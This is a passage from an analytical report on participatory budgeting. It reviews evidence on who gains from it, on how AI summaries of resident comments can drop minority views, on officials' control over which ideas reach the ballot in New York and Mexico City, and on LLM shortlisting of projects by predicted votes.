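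Shybalkina and Bifulco found that districts that adopted PB increased funding for tracts in the next-to-lowest income group more than the control group did, but they found no such shift towards the very poorest tracts. People in the poorest tracts may have voted less or had fewer organisations to campaign for them, but the spending figures alone don't show whether either was the reason. Location is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since residents of one tract may use a library in the next.

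These two findings are compatible, because a larger share for public housing would help some poor tenants even if the poorest tracts as a whole gained nothing. But the money stayed within each council district, so neither finding addresses Su's point about rich and poor districts.

### When better-off residents gain

Urbanet's *More Inclusive Cities for a Better Urban Future* describes residents of the 55 neighbourhoods in Surakarta (also known as Solo), Indonesia, meeting every year to agree on what they need, and calls the programme "Participatory Budgeting at its Best". To check where the money went, Grillos (2017), in *Participatory Budgeting and the Poor*, digitised records of infrastructure projects from when residents proposed them, when they ranked them and when the city carried them out. On average, the parts of neighbourhoods with more poor people received a smaller share, although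 results varied between neighbourhoods.

This is good evidence that a well-attended PB process with a good reputation can still distribute money regressively, but not that PB caused the bias against the poor. Grillos had no similar city without PB for comparison, and officials deciding alone might have favoured better-off areas even more. Detecting this kind of bias requires checking the spending records.

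The best evidence on local elites comes from *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013), which reports a randomised trial in 250 Afghan villages. The researchers worked with a national programme that gave villages grants, averaging about $31,000, for projects such as wells, roads and generators. In every village, an elected council drew up a list of projects after consulting residents. In half the villages, residents then chose from the list by secret ballot. In the other half, the council chose after an open meeting. Because the method was assigned at random, the two groups were unlikely to differ in other ways that mattered.

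Beath and colleagues asked ordinary men, male leaders and influential women beforehand which project they would choose, to see whose preferences predicted the outcome. Ordinary men's preferences did so under both ballots and meetings, but those of male and female elites did so only under meetings. Ballots also led to projects farther from the headman's house. Monitors judged that council members had more influence than other people in 98 per cent of the meetings they observed, and that the council settled the choice entirely in 35 per cent.

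Villagers were less satisfied where leaders got their way, and more satisfied in villages that held ballots. Beath and colleagues conclude that leaders chose differently to serve themselves, not because they knew more about what the village needed. The link between satisfaction and leaders' preferences is only suggestive, because the trial did not assign those preferences at random. The 2017 version in the *Journal of Development Economics* reports no systematic evidence that ballots increased the average impact of projects.

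The trial also did not test PB against decisions by officials alone, because it compared two ways of involving residents. The survey had no random sample of ordinary women. The finding about the headman's house is statistically weaker than the finding about preferences. It comes from 175 villages, only 98 of which still had the same headman when researchers recorded the locations. In a smaller trial in 49 Indonesian villages, voting had little effect on which projects won.

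Getting more ordinary residents to attend planning meetings may not be enough to stop elite capture. Sheely's *Mobilization, Participatory Planning Institutions, and Elite Capture* reports a field experiment in rural Kenya in which an environmental organisation encouraged people to attend a local government planning meeting. Many more came, but the government was no more likely to adopt the projects that citizens requested. The Kenyan residents could only make requests, unlike the Afghan voters, whose ballots bound the council.

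### Testing PB by experiment in Russia and Kenya

The first experimental evaluation of participatory budgeting (PB) itself took place in rural Russia. Researchers assigned some districts to receive PB with training for administrators. Others also got help from two full-time consultants, and a control group received neither. *Does Participatory Budgeting Improve Decentralized Public Service Delivery?* (Beuermann and Amelina, 2014) found that PB increased participation, local tax collection, satisfaction with services and the share of the budget that went to residents' stated priorities.

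These effects appeared only where local governments already had well-established administrative and political powers. Random assignment addresses the concern that only enthusiastic mayors adopt PB. But the study did not randomly assign how established a government's powers were, so other differences, such as wealth or the skill of local staff, could explain why only some governments saw effects. The treatment also included training and consultants, so a city that only announced a vote might achieve less.

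*Designing Local Democracy for Health* (Touchton and Grillos, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Elgeyo-Marakwet County, Kenya. The trial assigned 200 villages to choose a project through consultation, voting or structured discussion, and compared them with about 1,800 villages that followed the county's normal budget process. Infant mortality was 22 per cent lower on average in the participatory budgeting villages. The reduction was 29 per cent with discussion, 27 per cent with voting, and smaller with consultation.

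Every PB village had to choose a health project, such as a water supply, latrines or a clinic, so the result, though striking, does not show that residents would have put health first. The main comparison combines the effect of resident control with the effect of reserving money for health. Infant deaths are also rare in any one village, so a few deaths can change the estimate considerably. The comparison among the three formats is more informative about participation, since all of them led to health projects. It suggests that a binding vote or a serious discussion has a larger effect than asking for opinions.

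### How much of the evidence compares places

Most of the literature on PB can't show who gained. *The impact of participatory budgeting on health and wellbeing*, a review of research up to May 2018, searched 21 databases and found 37 evaluations that met its criteria. Twenty-three were case studies, ten of which covered a single programme. Thirteen were quantitative studies without random assignment, and one, the Russian trial, was randomised. Twenty-four of the 37 came from South America. Of these, 19 were from Brazil, including seven that focused on Porto Alegre.

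Case studies can show how a delegate's idea became a clinic, or why an agency rejected it, but not what a city would have built without participatory budgeting. Researchers also have reason to study well-known programmes, so a literature made up largely of case studies may make participatory budgeting look better than it is.

Only eight evaluations in the review measured health or social outcomes. Five looked at infant mortality, all in Brazil, and their results were mixed, although Gonçalves found a reduction, as did Touchton and Wampler. Some findings from outside Brazil are more discouraging. For example, a study of 219 districts in Peru found no improvement in water services.

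Research since then has not filled the gap. *Participatory budgeting and well-being* (Touchton, McNulty and Wampler, 2023) reviewed evidence from five regions and found signs of benefits in Peru and South Korea as well as Brazil, but very few rigorous studies that compared large numbers of places. Brazil dominates the research partly because it publishes spending and health figures for every municipality. It also had the largest PB budgets and the most explicit aim of helping the poor, so its results may be a weak guide to a $500,000 fund in Massachusetts.

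### Why some programmes achieve more

The Open Government Partnership is an international network that promotes transparency and participation. Its paper *Participatory Budgeting: Does Evidence Match Enthusiasm?* says PB has larger effects when it has strong government support, enough money and an organised civil society. Touchton and Wampler's results show that time also matters. Spending on health and sanitation was 23 per cent higher in cities with eight or more years of PB than in cities without it, while programmes less than four years old showed no significant increase.

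Residents can't use participatory budgeting (PB) to build a sewer if the fund is only large enough for benches. The Open Government Partnership contrasts Blumenau, in southern Brazil, where a small fund paid for minor improvements to existing schools and clinics, with Porto Alegre and Belo Horizonte, which allocated tens of millions of dollars a year through PB. But cities able to do that already had money to invest. Gonçalves notes that Workers' Party mayors who did not adopt PB often had little left for new works after debts and wages. Some of the apparent effect of a large PB fund may therefore come from sound city finances.

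The effect of mayoral support is even harder to separate from that of PB. A mayor who sends staff to assemblies and makes sure winning projects get built may also hire more nurses, and both could reduce infant deaths. Touchton and Wampler accounted for the mayor's party, but two mayors from the same party can differ a lot in commitment. In Porto Alegre, political support produced the planning office and the rules that protected residents' decisions, so it may make little sense to ask what PB would have achieved without that support.

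Organised groups support participatory budgeting (PB) by bringing people to meetings and monitoring construction, and PB also gives residents a reason to organise. Touchton and Wampler estimate that PB was associated with 8 per cent more civil society organisations. They found no sign that more organisations led cities to adopt PB, though they had counts of organisations only for 2002 and 2005.

The pattern over time may simply reflect which programmes survive. Mayors can drop PB at any point, so programmes that last eight years probably had money, support and visible results from the beginning. If weak programmes close early, the average old programme will look better than the average new one even if no programme ever improves. Following the same cities year by year reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because cities where PB is improving are also more likely to keep it.

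A better test would vary one condition at a time, for example by giving randomly chosen districts larger funds under the same rules. Until someone does this, a city can reasonably treat the four conditions as warnings about what a small, poorly supported programme will probably fail to do, but not as instructions for designing a successful one, because nobody knows how much each condition contributes.

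### What AI would learn from past results

A city that has run PB for ten years might train an AI model on its record of ideas, votes and funded projects. The model could help delegates pick promising ideas from 1,100 submissions, or draft a list of projects similar to those residents chose before. Its suggestions would reproduce the distribution of money in the earlier results.

A model trained on Surakarta's funded projects would predict fewer projects in poor areas. Removing income from the data would not fix this, because a neighbourhood's name can carry much the same information. In New York, a model tuned to match participatory budgeting results would favour schools and streets over parks, but nothing in the record would make it send more money to the poorest tracts.

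In the Afghan trial, one group of villages made choices after meetings and a second group, similar at the start, made them by ballot. Leaders' preferences shaped only the first group's choices. A model trained on records of those meetings would partly reflect what village leaders wanted, and officials could easily mistake its recommendations for the wishes of the whole village.

A model trained on Brazilian records could learn a different bias. If the records come from places where an index gave poor neighbourhoods more money per person, the model might repeat that pattern in a city that never agreed to such a rule. Many people would prefer that pattern to Surakarta's, but residents should be able to argue about it openly before software applies it.

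Testing a model's accuracy would not expose these problems, because a model that predicted past winners perfectly would also reproduce past unfairness. Organisers would have to group the model's recommendations by neighbourhood income and compare them with a distribution the city had chosen in advance. Spending records can help with the comparison, but the choice of distribution depends on contested values. A published vote-counting rule does not learn from past results, although it can only select from the projects that reach the ballot.

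## Do AI summaries keep minority views?

Many ideas that residents submit are dropped well before the ballot. When a city receives more than a thousand submissions, few people read them all. Most rely on a summary, so a view that the summary leaves out may have no further influence.

### From a thousand comments to one page

To summarise a consultation, people or software sort the comments by topic, decide which topics to report and describe each one. A small group's view can be lost at any of these steps. Suppose the town planning a footbridge receives 1,000 comments, and 20 come from wheelchair users who say the ramp will be too steep.

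Analysts who sort comments by hand usually read a sample, list its themes, and then note which of them each remaining comment mentions. The standard advice at Britain's Department for Transport is to build the list from 100 to 200 responses, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). An analyst who read 100 of the town's comments at random would have about a one in eight chance of missing all 20 about the ramp.

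An LLM can read every comment, but officials can't use a list of hundreds of themes, so the software has to shorten it. The department's tool, CAT, goes through the comments several times in different random orders, which produces many overlapping themes, then merges them with further LLM calls. "The ramp is too steep" could easily disappear into "accessibility" or "bridge design". Something similar happened in Scotland with Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that one theme combined all "protected characteristics", the legal term for traits such as age and disability, until officials split it up.

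Officials then tend to look at the most common themes, and the ramp, at 2 per cent of comments, would be near the bottom. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covered a consultation on disability benefits, checked whether the tool's errors changed the ranking of themes. It excluded themes found in fewer than 5 per cent of responses, on the grounds that they have less effect on the overall interpretation. That is sensible for finding the main messages, but it would exclude the ramp, whose gradient determines whether 20 people can use the bridge at all.

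A minority view that reaches the summary can still lose its meaning in the wording. "Some residents raised concerns about access" is accurate, but an engineer couldn't tell from it what to change. Gudiño-Rosero warns that statements written to bridge opposing sides may include minority concerns and still hide the controversy that voters need to see. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) criticises AI mediators on similar grounds.

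CAT and Consult keep the list of themes from each stage, so people can check what was left out. A chatbot asked to summarize all the comments does everything in one step, so nobody can see where the ramp was left out.

### What DeliberationBank measured

The most detailed test of such one-step summaries is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduced a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers asked 300 Americans to write an opinion on each of ten questions, such as how to change tipping and whether the government should provide basic health insurance. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these 3,000 opinions.

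The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people, six for each summary. Each wrote an opinion on the question before reading the summary. They then rated how well the summary represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

Repeating this for many models would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs against every opinion each summary covered. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62.

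Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that LLMs make poor use of larger sets. But the scores did not fall, so a summary of 300 opinions served its average contributor about as well as a summary of 100. The plateau is more worrying for a city that expects extra comments to improve the summary.

Eleven of the 18 models did better on yes-or-no questions than on open ones, probably because open questions draw more varied answers. A call for budget ideas is a very open question.

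### Two kinds of minority

An average score can hide who gets left out. To check for this, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether President Trump's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from most Americans', and treated those who said yes as a minority.

They also used software to find statistically unusual opinions. It turned each opinion into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lay close together, and picked out those farthest from their neighbours. It compared opinions on AI only with others about the same topic, and opinions on tariffs only with others on the same side, so an unusual opinion on tariffs was one with an unusual reason behind it.

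The table shows how much lower each group scored than everyone else on representativeness, which is how well a summary captures a person's opinion.

| Group | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI and daily life |
|---|---|---|
| People who said they were in a minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People with statistically unusual opinions | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Groups chosen at random | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

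The gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference between the highest and lowest average scores among the 18 models. The random groups were the same size as the groups with unusual opinions, so group size alone does not explain why those opinions scored lower. When the researchers repeated the test for unusual opinions on all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036.

Fewer than 10 per cent of the people in at least one minority were in both, mainly because people have to guess what others think. One participant who felt out of step wrote, as many others had, that it was too early to tell whether tariffs would help. Another made the very rare argument that tariffs would restart conversations about race, but did not feel unusual at all. The researchers suggest that summaries miss people who feel alone because these people often write hesitantly, and miss unusual arguments because models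 concentrate on common patterns.

The minority that matters most in contested spending differs somewhat from both groups. If 200 of the town's 1,000 commenters want paving instead of a bridge, and all give the same ordinary reasons, they are outnumbered but not statistically unusual. They may also believe that most people agree with them. DeliberationBank has no separate result for people like these.

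The scores also depend on DeliberationJudge, whose ratings correlate only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect). General-purpose LLMs did worse as judges. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, DeliberationJudge's correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. It may also be worse at recognising hesitant or odd opinions in a summary, which would give those opinions low scores even if the summary treated them fairly. The evidence for a gap is good enough to act on, but the size of the gap will be uncertain until people from small groups judge the summaries themselves.

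The researchers also tested whether summaries depend on the order in which a model receives the comments, and found no meaningful effect. They gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and an opinion's position in the list made no consistent difference to how well the summary represented it. Enríquez and colleagues nevertheless cite this research as evidence that order matters, and the cited paper's introduction lists "order bias" among its findings.

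### Newer models and possible remedies

The models in DeliberationBank date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much more capable. No comparable test of how 2026 models treat minority views in a public consultation seems to exist yet. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark published in November, comes close, but it tested how models write comments about proposed US regulations. About 60 per cent of the claims in the AI-written comments concerned procedure, against 16 per cent in people's comments, and the AI-written comments contained almost no personal experience. *DOCKET* suggests that AI summaries would show the same pattern, which is plausible, but the benchmark did not test summaries.

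More capable models alone might not solve the problem. On the ten DeliberationBank questions, the gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, even though the models differed greatly in size. The task may be part of the cause, because the researchers asked each model for "an overall summary", which encourages a focus on what most people wrote. Asking for every distinct objection might have produced a different result.

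One test did use real participatory budgeting data. In *Supporting Scalable e-Participation through LLM-Assisted Proposal Writing and Summarisation*, presented at the information systems conference AMCIS, Domingues, Neto and colleagues (2026) describe a system that helps residents turn informal ideas into proposals that meet the rules, then summarises those proposals. They report no hallucinations, meaning that the model invented nothing. This matters to anyone whose proposal goes through such a system, but a summary that invents nothing can still omit some residents' views.

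To avoid losing minority views, CAT searches separately for "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that could matter for policy. In its first live uses, reviewers ended up with 749 of these alongside 480 main themes. A wheelchair user's comment about the ramp would have a much better chance of being noticed on such a list than in a ranking by frequency.

Another approach is to select real comments instead of rewriting them, so people's views appear in their own words. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways to do this, including balanced justified representation, the standard that generative social choice uses. Under this standard, each comment on a list of seven has to represent roughly a seventh of the participants, so a group much smaller than that isn't guaranteed a comment. The list would need 50 comments to guarantee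 one for the 20 wheelchair users.

*WARP* (2026) aims instead for summaries that give views space in proportion to how common they are. In one of its tests, an AI judge is told that giving a 10 per cent minority the same weight as a 70 per cent majority is misleading, and that a rare opinion "should be mentioned but not over-emphasized". Such a summary would help a reader who wants to know what most people think. An engineer looking for faults in the bridge would prefer a list in which each fault appears once, however many people noticed it. No technical test can settle which summary is fairer, so a city should decide what its summary is for before choosing a method.

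Gudiño-Rosero proposes that a political party's digital twin state a recommendation and then list the points on which the party's representatives disagree. A summary of budget comments could do the same. The thesis does not establish whether this format would cover as many views.

### Bowling Green and Consult

Warren County in Kentucky, which includes Bowling Green, asked residents in early 2025 what they wanted the area to be like in 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part. WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*, a local television report, counted 3,940 ideas and 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. Residents voted on one another's ideas using Polis, the platform from Taiwan's ride-sharing debate. Sensemaker, an LLM-based tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and measured how much agreement each idea had. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents'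 ideas* says this took minutes instead of the days or weeks a team would have needed.

Public attention went mainly to what people agreed on. StateScoop, a news site about state government, listed nearly unanimous ideas, such as bringing in medical specialists so that patients wouldn't have to travel to Nashville. In the Bowling Green Daily News article *What Could BG Be?*, the county's leader said that more than 80 per cent of the feedback on reusing the riverfront was positive.

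The public report, What Could BG Be?, also puts a small number of comments on international relations and local taxation in a category called "Other". This did little harm in an exercise where participants didn't have to choose between ideas such as the riverfront and a heart specialist. In a contested budget, people who object to paying more tax might be one of the main sides.

Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that the tool saved 28 days of work on average, and that 83 per cent of residents surveyed believed the report would lead to a better plan. Neither figure measures whether small groups could find their views in the report.

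The UK government has tested Consult more thoroughly, though its Incubator for AI was testing its own tool. Consult produces a list of themes, officials edit it, and an LLM then marks which themes each response contains. Reviewers correct the marks, and the evaluators use an F1 score to measure how closely the original and corrected marks agree. The score combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer sees two themes in a response and Consult finds only one of them, the score is two-thirds.

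Consult scored 0.76 in its first live use, a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as injections. It was much worse at detecting when a theme was missing from the list. Reviewers marked responses as "Other" 793 times, while Consult did so only 47 times. Some of the reviewers' "Other" marks were mistakes or recorded a negative tone. But when reviewers went back to these responses, they often found that Consult's original long list had included the point, which was lost when the list was shortened. Makinson and colleagues therefore recommend keeping more of the long list.

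The evaluation on disability benefits was far larger, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 responses. Agreement between Consult and a single reviewer scored 0.816, while agreement between two reviewers scored 0.710. The Incubator for AI concludes that agreement was higher between Consult and reviewers than among the reviewers themselves. But the two scores come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. Reviewers also started from Consult's answers, which makes agreement with Consult more likely.

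Consult did equally well for disabled and non-disabled people. Reviewers chose "none of the above", meaning that a response raised a substantive point missing from the list, for 4.41 per cent of responses from disabled people and 4.39 per cent from others. This is reassuring about large groups, but the overall rate of 4.5 per cent means that the list missed a substantive point in more than 3,000 responses in the main phase.

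### People lose views too

The Department for Transport ran part of its evaluation blind so that reviewers would not start from the tool's answers. People and CAT separately analysed the same 9,100 responses to 11 questions. CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people found, or 75 per cent, ranging from 57 to 85 per cent across questions. In live use, where reviewers edited CAT's list instead of writing their own, the figure was 90 per cent. Better models in later versions explain some of the improvement, but reviewers probably also accepted themes they would not have thought of themselves.

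Half of CAT's themes had no match on the human list. Some may have been invented or trivial, and others may have been real themes that the analysts missed. The evaluation did not separate these cases, and it used an LLM to match themes, which added some error. The Department for Transport looked for studies in which separate teams of people listed themes from the same responses, and found none. A second human team might have found 90 per cent of the first team's themes, or only 60, so the evaluation does not show that CAT loses a quarter of what people keep.

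The evidence is better for marking themes in individual responses, because several people often mark the same responses. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.52 among human analysts and 0.56 between the analysts and CAT. On one question, trained researchers had prepared the comparison, and they agreed with each other considerably more than with CAT. AI's advantage may therefore depend on how skilled and careful the people are.

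AI summaries probably represent minority views less well than common ones, but nobody knows whether they do this worse than the summaries city staff already write. No study seems to compare how well human and AI summaries of the same comments cover minority views. CAT's blind test compares lists of themes, and DeliberationBank has no summaries written by people. In the Habermas Machine experiment, a model and human mediators both wrote statements from participants' opinions. Sharoff notes that people preferred the model's statements, but this does not show which statements covered more views.

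A small city can combine the two. Reviewers of Consult's work took a median of about 20 seconds per response. At a similar pace, one person could check 1,100 budget ideas against an AI's list of themes in a little over six hours. According to People Powered's *Using AI during a participatory process, part 1*, members of the British public wanted more human checking of Consult on sensitive and local issues, and participatory budgeting often involves both.

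### Why a count of comments is not a measure of support

The Department for Transport tells its staff to write "a dominant view was" instead of reporting that, for example, 47 per cent of residents want better lighting. Software can produce such a figure once it has marked the themes in every comment. The Department avoids these figures partly because people choose whether to respond to a consultation, and those who are angry or well organised are more likely to write than those who are content or busy. If 300 of 1,100 budget ideas ask for tennis courts, the city may have many tennis players, or one club may have encouraged its members to write in.

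Campaigns make it harder to tell how widely a view is held. A call for evidence on the water industry in England and Wales drew more than 50,000 responses. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* also covered surveys run by two campaigns, and labelled them as campaign surveys. Without those labels, a reader could mistake one group's success in mobilising supporters for widespread opinion.

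More precise software does not make the responses representative of the public. CAT gives a margin of error for how common each theme is, but calculates it as if the responses were a random sample. With 25,000 responses the margin would be tiny, but the figure could still be far from what the public thinks. A comment also records only what its writer chose to mention. Someone who asks for lighting may care even more about buses, or may not want lighting if it means losing the footbridge.

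Votes on each idea, as in Bowling Green, are a better guide to support because people can back a proposal that someone else wrote, though voters also choose whether to take part. In participatory budgeting a ballot usually follows, so the summary does not have to measure support. Voters can still reject tennis courts if the summary exaggerates demand for them, but they may never get the chance to vote for a ramp that it leaves out.

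## Who decides what reaches the ballot?

Before anyone can vote on an idea that makes it into the summary, staff estimate its cost and may merge it with similar ideas, rewrite it to fit the rules, or reject it. Political scientists call power over this stage agenda control, and it can settle a dispute without a vote. Suppose the engineers in the town with $300,000 left price the footbridge at $350,000. The bridge is then ineligible, and the north side has lost before voting opens. The estimate may be honest, but the engineers could also have priced a narrower bridge, and nobody required them to.

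Few cities publish how many ideas they reject and why. Zambrano, Contet and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) that in one Cambridge cycle, more than 1,300 ideas became 20 proposals over several months. Delegates often combine several ideas into one proposal, so these totals don't mean that they rejected 98 per cent of the ideas. A list of reasons for each rejection would be more informative than the totals.

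### What counts as feasible in New York

In New York, residents pitch ideas at neighbourhood assemblies, and volunteer delegates develop them over the winter with the city agencies that would build the projects. Su's *Re-Engaging the Disenfranchised* (2016) describes agency staff as both facilitators and gatekeepers. The official who explains to delegates how to propose a project also helps decide whether it is feasible.

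Some agencies used "feasibility" to mean more than whether a project could be built. One official told Su that the agency would work with what was "already within the framework of the types of projects that we already fund". An idea can fail that test simply because it is new. Other officials complained that delegates were uninformed or wanted benefits for themselves, but none named a PB proposal they thought unreasonable.

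Some participants told interviewers that the eligibility rules virtually guaranteed projects like those the agencies usually funded. The researcher Hollie Russon Gilman classed 62 per cent of the projects funded in New York's first year as conventional and 38 per cent as innovative. Su wanted to know more about how Gilman distinguished the two. A conventional project also isn't proof that an agency controlled the choice, since many residents do want ordinary repairs.

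Su and a colleague traced proposals from the first assemblies to the final vote. In District 39, where online ideas did well, most neighbourhood assemblies produced no winning project in the first year, although many people took part. Parents at comparatively well-resourced schools campaigned for new technology. The former organiser who needed a law firm's help eventually left, disgusted that people "contorted" projects to present them as technology needs.

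People without professional training can succeed, especially with an organisation behind them. Corin Mills had dropped out of high school and served a short jail sentence before joining the process through a support group. Mills helped develop a proposal for a laptop lab shared by nine public schools, which won $450,000.

Su's evidence comes mainly from interviews in 2014 and 2015. The interviews are good for understanding how an idea gets dropped, but not for counting how many workable ideas the agencies turned away.

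### Winning projects that nobody builds

Officials also have power after the vote, because they carry out the results. Mexico City publishes unusually detailed figures on this. Each of its 1,837 neighbourhoods and villages chooses a project, the city's 16 boroughs carry out the projects, and residents' committees monitor the work.

By the end of February 2026, 263 of these committees, or 14 per cent, had reported that the project chosen for 2025 was finished, according to the Instituto Electoral de la Ciudad de México's *Informe sobre la ejecución del Presupuesto Participativo 2025* (2026). The true share of finished projects is probably higher, because 37 per cent of neighbourhoods and villages filed no committee report. No committee in the borough of Milpa Alta filed one, for example, but the borough reported that physical work was complete in all 11 of its listed villages.

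Judicial elections had pushed the vote back to August, which left the boroughs only four months to hire contractors and build. The short schedule can't be the whole explanation, since all the boroughs had the same calendar, yet 70 per cent of committees in Miguel Hidalgo reported a finished project, compared with 1 per cent in Iztapalapa. Differences in reporting may account for part of the gap.

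Boroughs also declared 37 winning projects impossible, even though all of them had passed screening. Sixteen, more than half of them for water tanks, would have broken a 10 per cent limit on one category of spending. For nine others, the authorities had already done the work, were doing it or planned to do it. Dropping those nine was reasonable, since a borough shouldn't pay to replace new street lights. But one project depended on a building outside the neighbourhood, and staff could have checked the building's location before the vote.

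Residents picked a replacement in 33 of the 37 cases and decided to build nothing in the other four. The people of La Guadalupe, in the south-west of the city, voted for water tanks, then learned these were impossible. They chose security cameras instead, and in January 2026 the borough told them the cameras were impossible too. By then the deadline for choosing another project had passed.

Deliberative Democracy Digest's *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation* reports that local authorities in Mexico City could present their own ideas as citizens' proposals, while winning projects from residents went unbuilt. A borough that presents its own idea this way gets both the project it wanted and a public vote in its favour. The article attributes the problem to a lack of strong civil society organisations, but gives no figures on how often it happened.

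### Capture and attempts to prevent it

Capture occurs when officials, parties, organised groups or local elites control a process for ends that other residents do not share. Officials can do this by setting cost estimates and defining what is feasible, while organised groups can submit many ideas and campaign for them. People with free time and experience of writing applications have an advantage even if they do not seek control.

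Elected politicians can use participatory budgeting for patronage, handing out public money to win support. In New York, council members still control the money that residents vote on. Spending there is consistent with politicians spreading money more widely around their districts, according to *Does participatory budgeting alter public spending*, an article from bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. But the usual limit of $1 million per district could also explain this pattern, because it keeps projects small. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *How People's Budgets Advance Local Democracy*, Su describes local politicians using the same participatory budgeting rules for very different ends, and warns against putting too much faith in institutional design.

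Mexico City has tried several safeguards against official control. One is a lottery, described in Serieys Zárate's *En medio de irregulares en el proceso de los Presupuestos Participativos* (2023), in which the electoral institute draws five experts for the commission that evaluates proposals. This makes it harder for a borough to pick experts who will agree with it. Serieys Zárate complains, however, that the law also lets boroughs take part in the whole process. No study seems to have tested whether the lottery changes which ideas pass.

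Residents can also go to court. In July 2026 the city's electoral court, the Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de México, overturned a screening decision by the borough of Gustavo A. Madero (*TECDMX-JEL-390/2026 Y TECDMX-JEL-391/2026*). Such cases can come too late to help, even when the court examines them. In December 2025 the court agreed that a borough could not carry out a project that had won in the 2023 process (*TECDMX-JEL-348/2025*).

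The committees that monitor construction have had limited success. The Instituto Electoral de la Ciudad de México reports that 44 per cent of them were invited to observe how the borough awarded contracts, and that 35 per cent checked what the contractors delivered. Although 165 committees noticed possible failures or misuse of money by boroughs, only 34 filed a complaint. Some may have thought the problem was minor or doubted that complaining would help.

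Safeguards against organised groups mostly concern how people meet. Deliberative Democracy Digest credits New York's facilitators with preventing well-organised groups from dominating, through their focus on fairness when developing projects. Su found that outreach in residents' own languages brought in many people who rarely take part in politics. Yet the District 39 assemblies show that a well-run meeting can't protect an idea through the months of negotiation that follow. Secret ballots have a similar limit. In the Afghan villages, they reduced leaders' influence over the final choice, but elected councils still drew up the list of options.

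### Shortlisting by predicted votes

AI could take over part of the screening. Zambrano and colleagues tested whether software can predict which projects will be popular, using data from Toulouse in France and from Wrocław and Warsaw in Poland. They used only public information, such as each project's title, category, district and cost, and the total votes for projects in the previous round. They removed some demographic information about voters from the Wrocław data.

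They first tried the simplest approach, asking an LLM to pick the most popular projects from a list. Its choices were close to random, and giving it a list of previous winners made them worse.

They did better by asking for an estimate of each project's votes and ranking the projects by those estimates. They compared two LLMs, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3, with two older kinds of statistical model. The most successful version overall gave the LLM the 20% of past projects most similar to the new one in title and other details, plus three similar projects from the same district, along with the votes each had won.

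They measured accuracy with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is the share of pairs the prediction orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. A score of 0.5 means three-quarters of the pairs are in the right order.

The table compares Mistral Large 3 with XGBoost, one of the statistical models.

| Vote | XGBoost: district, category and cost only | XGBoost: titles added | Mistral: no past results | Mistral: similar past projects |
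|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse 2024 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Wrocław 2017 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Wrocław 2018 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Warsaw 2022 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Warsaw 2023 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Warsaw 2024 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Given similar past projects, Mistral put 70 to 78 per cent of pairs in the right order. XGBoost got 59 to 69 per cent right using only the district, category and cost, so a fair amount of the result can be predicted without reading any text. Full project descriptions raised Mistral's score to 0.46 in Toulouse but lowered it to 0.33 in Wrocław in 2017.

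Mistral did surprisingly well in Warsaw without any past results. Its training data may have contained more about Warsaw, or may have included the votes themselves. To check for the second possibility, Zambrano and colleagues tested whether the LLMs could reproduce project descriptions, costs and districts, and the LLMs could not. But the sample came from Toulouse and Wrocław, so the test does not rule out that the training data included Warsaw's votes.

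A fairly accurate ranking can still make a poor shortlist. Zambrano and colleagues report that Toulouse would have had to keep at least 140 of its 183 projects to include every actual winner, whichever LLM it used. The exact number deserves little weight because their figure for a random ranking, about 132, is far too low. If the 183 projects were in random order, the last of the 72 winners would usually be among the final few. It is still reasonable to conclude, as they do, that a shortlist sure to contain every winner may be almost as long as the original list.

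The largest gap in the evidence is that Zambrano and colleagues did not have the raw proposals, so their software reordered lists that committees had already shortened. Nobody knows how it would treat the vague, duplicated or impractical ideas that make up much of a real first round. The researchers also did not compare the software with residents doing the same job.

### What a popularity screen would leave out

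Suppose older tenants ask for a laundry, as they did in Su's account of New York, but the city's records contain no laundry projects. Software that looks for similar past projects might find plumbing repairs, predict few votes and rank the laundry near the bottom. If the city then leaves it off the ballot, nobody can vote for it, and next year's records will still contain no laundry projects.

When the software wrongly screens out a project, no vote can expose the error, as one would if the software had overestimated the project. The past data have the same weakness, because ideas that agencies habitually reject never appear on a ballot. A model trained on New York's results might therefore reproduce an agency's idea of feasibility as if it were public opinion.

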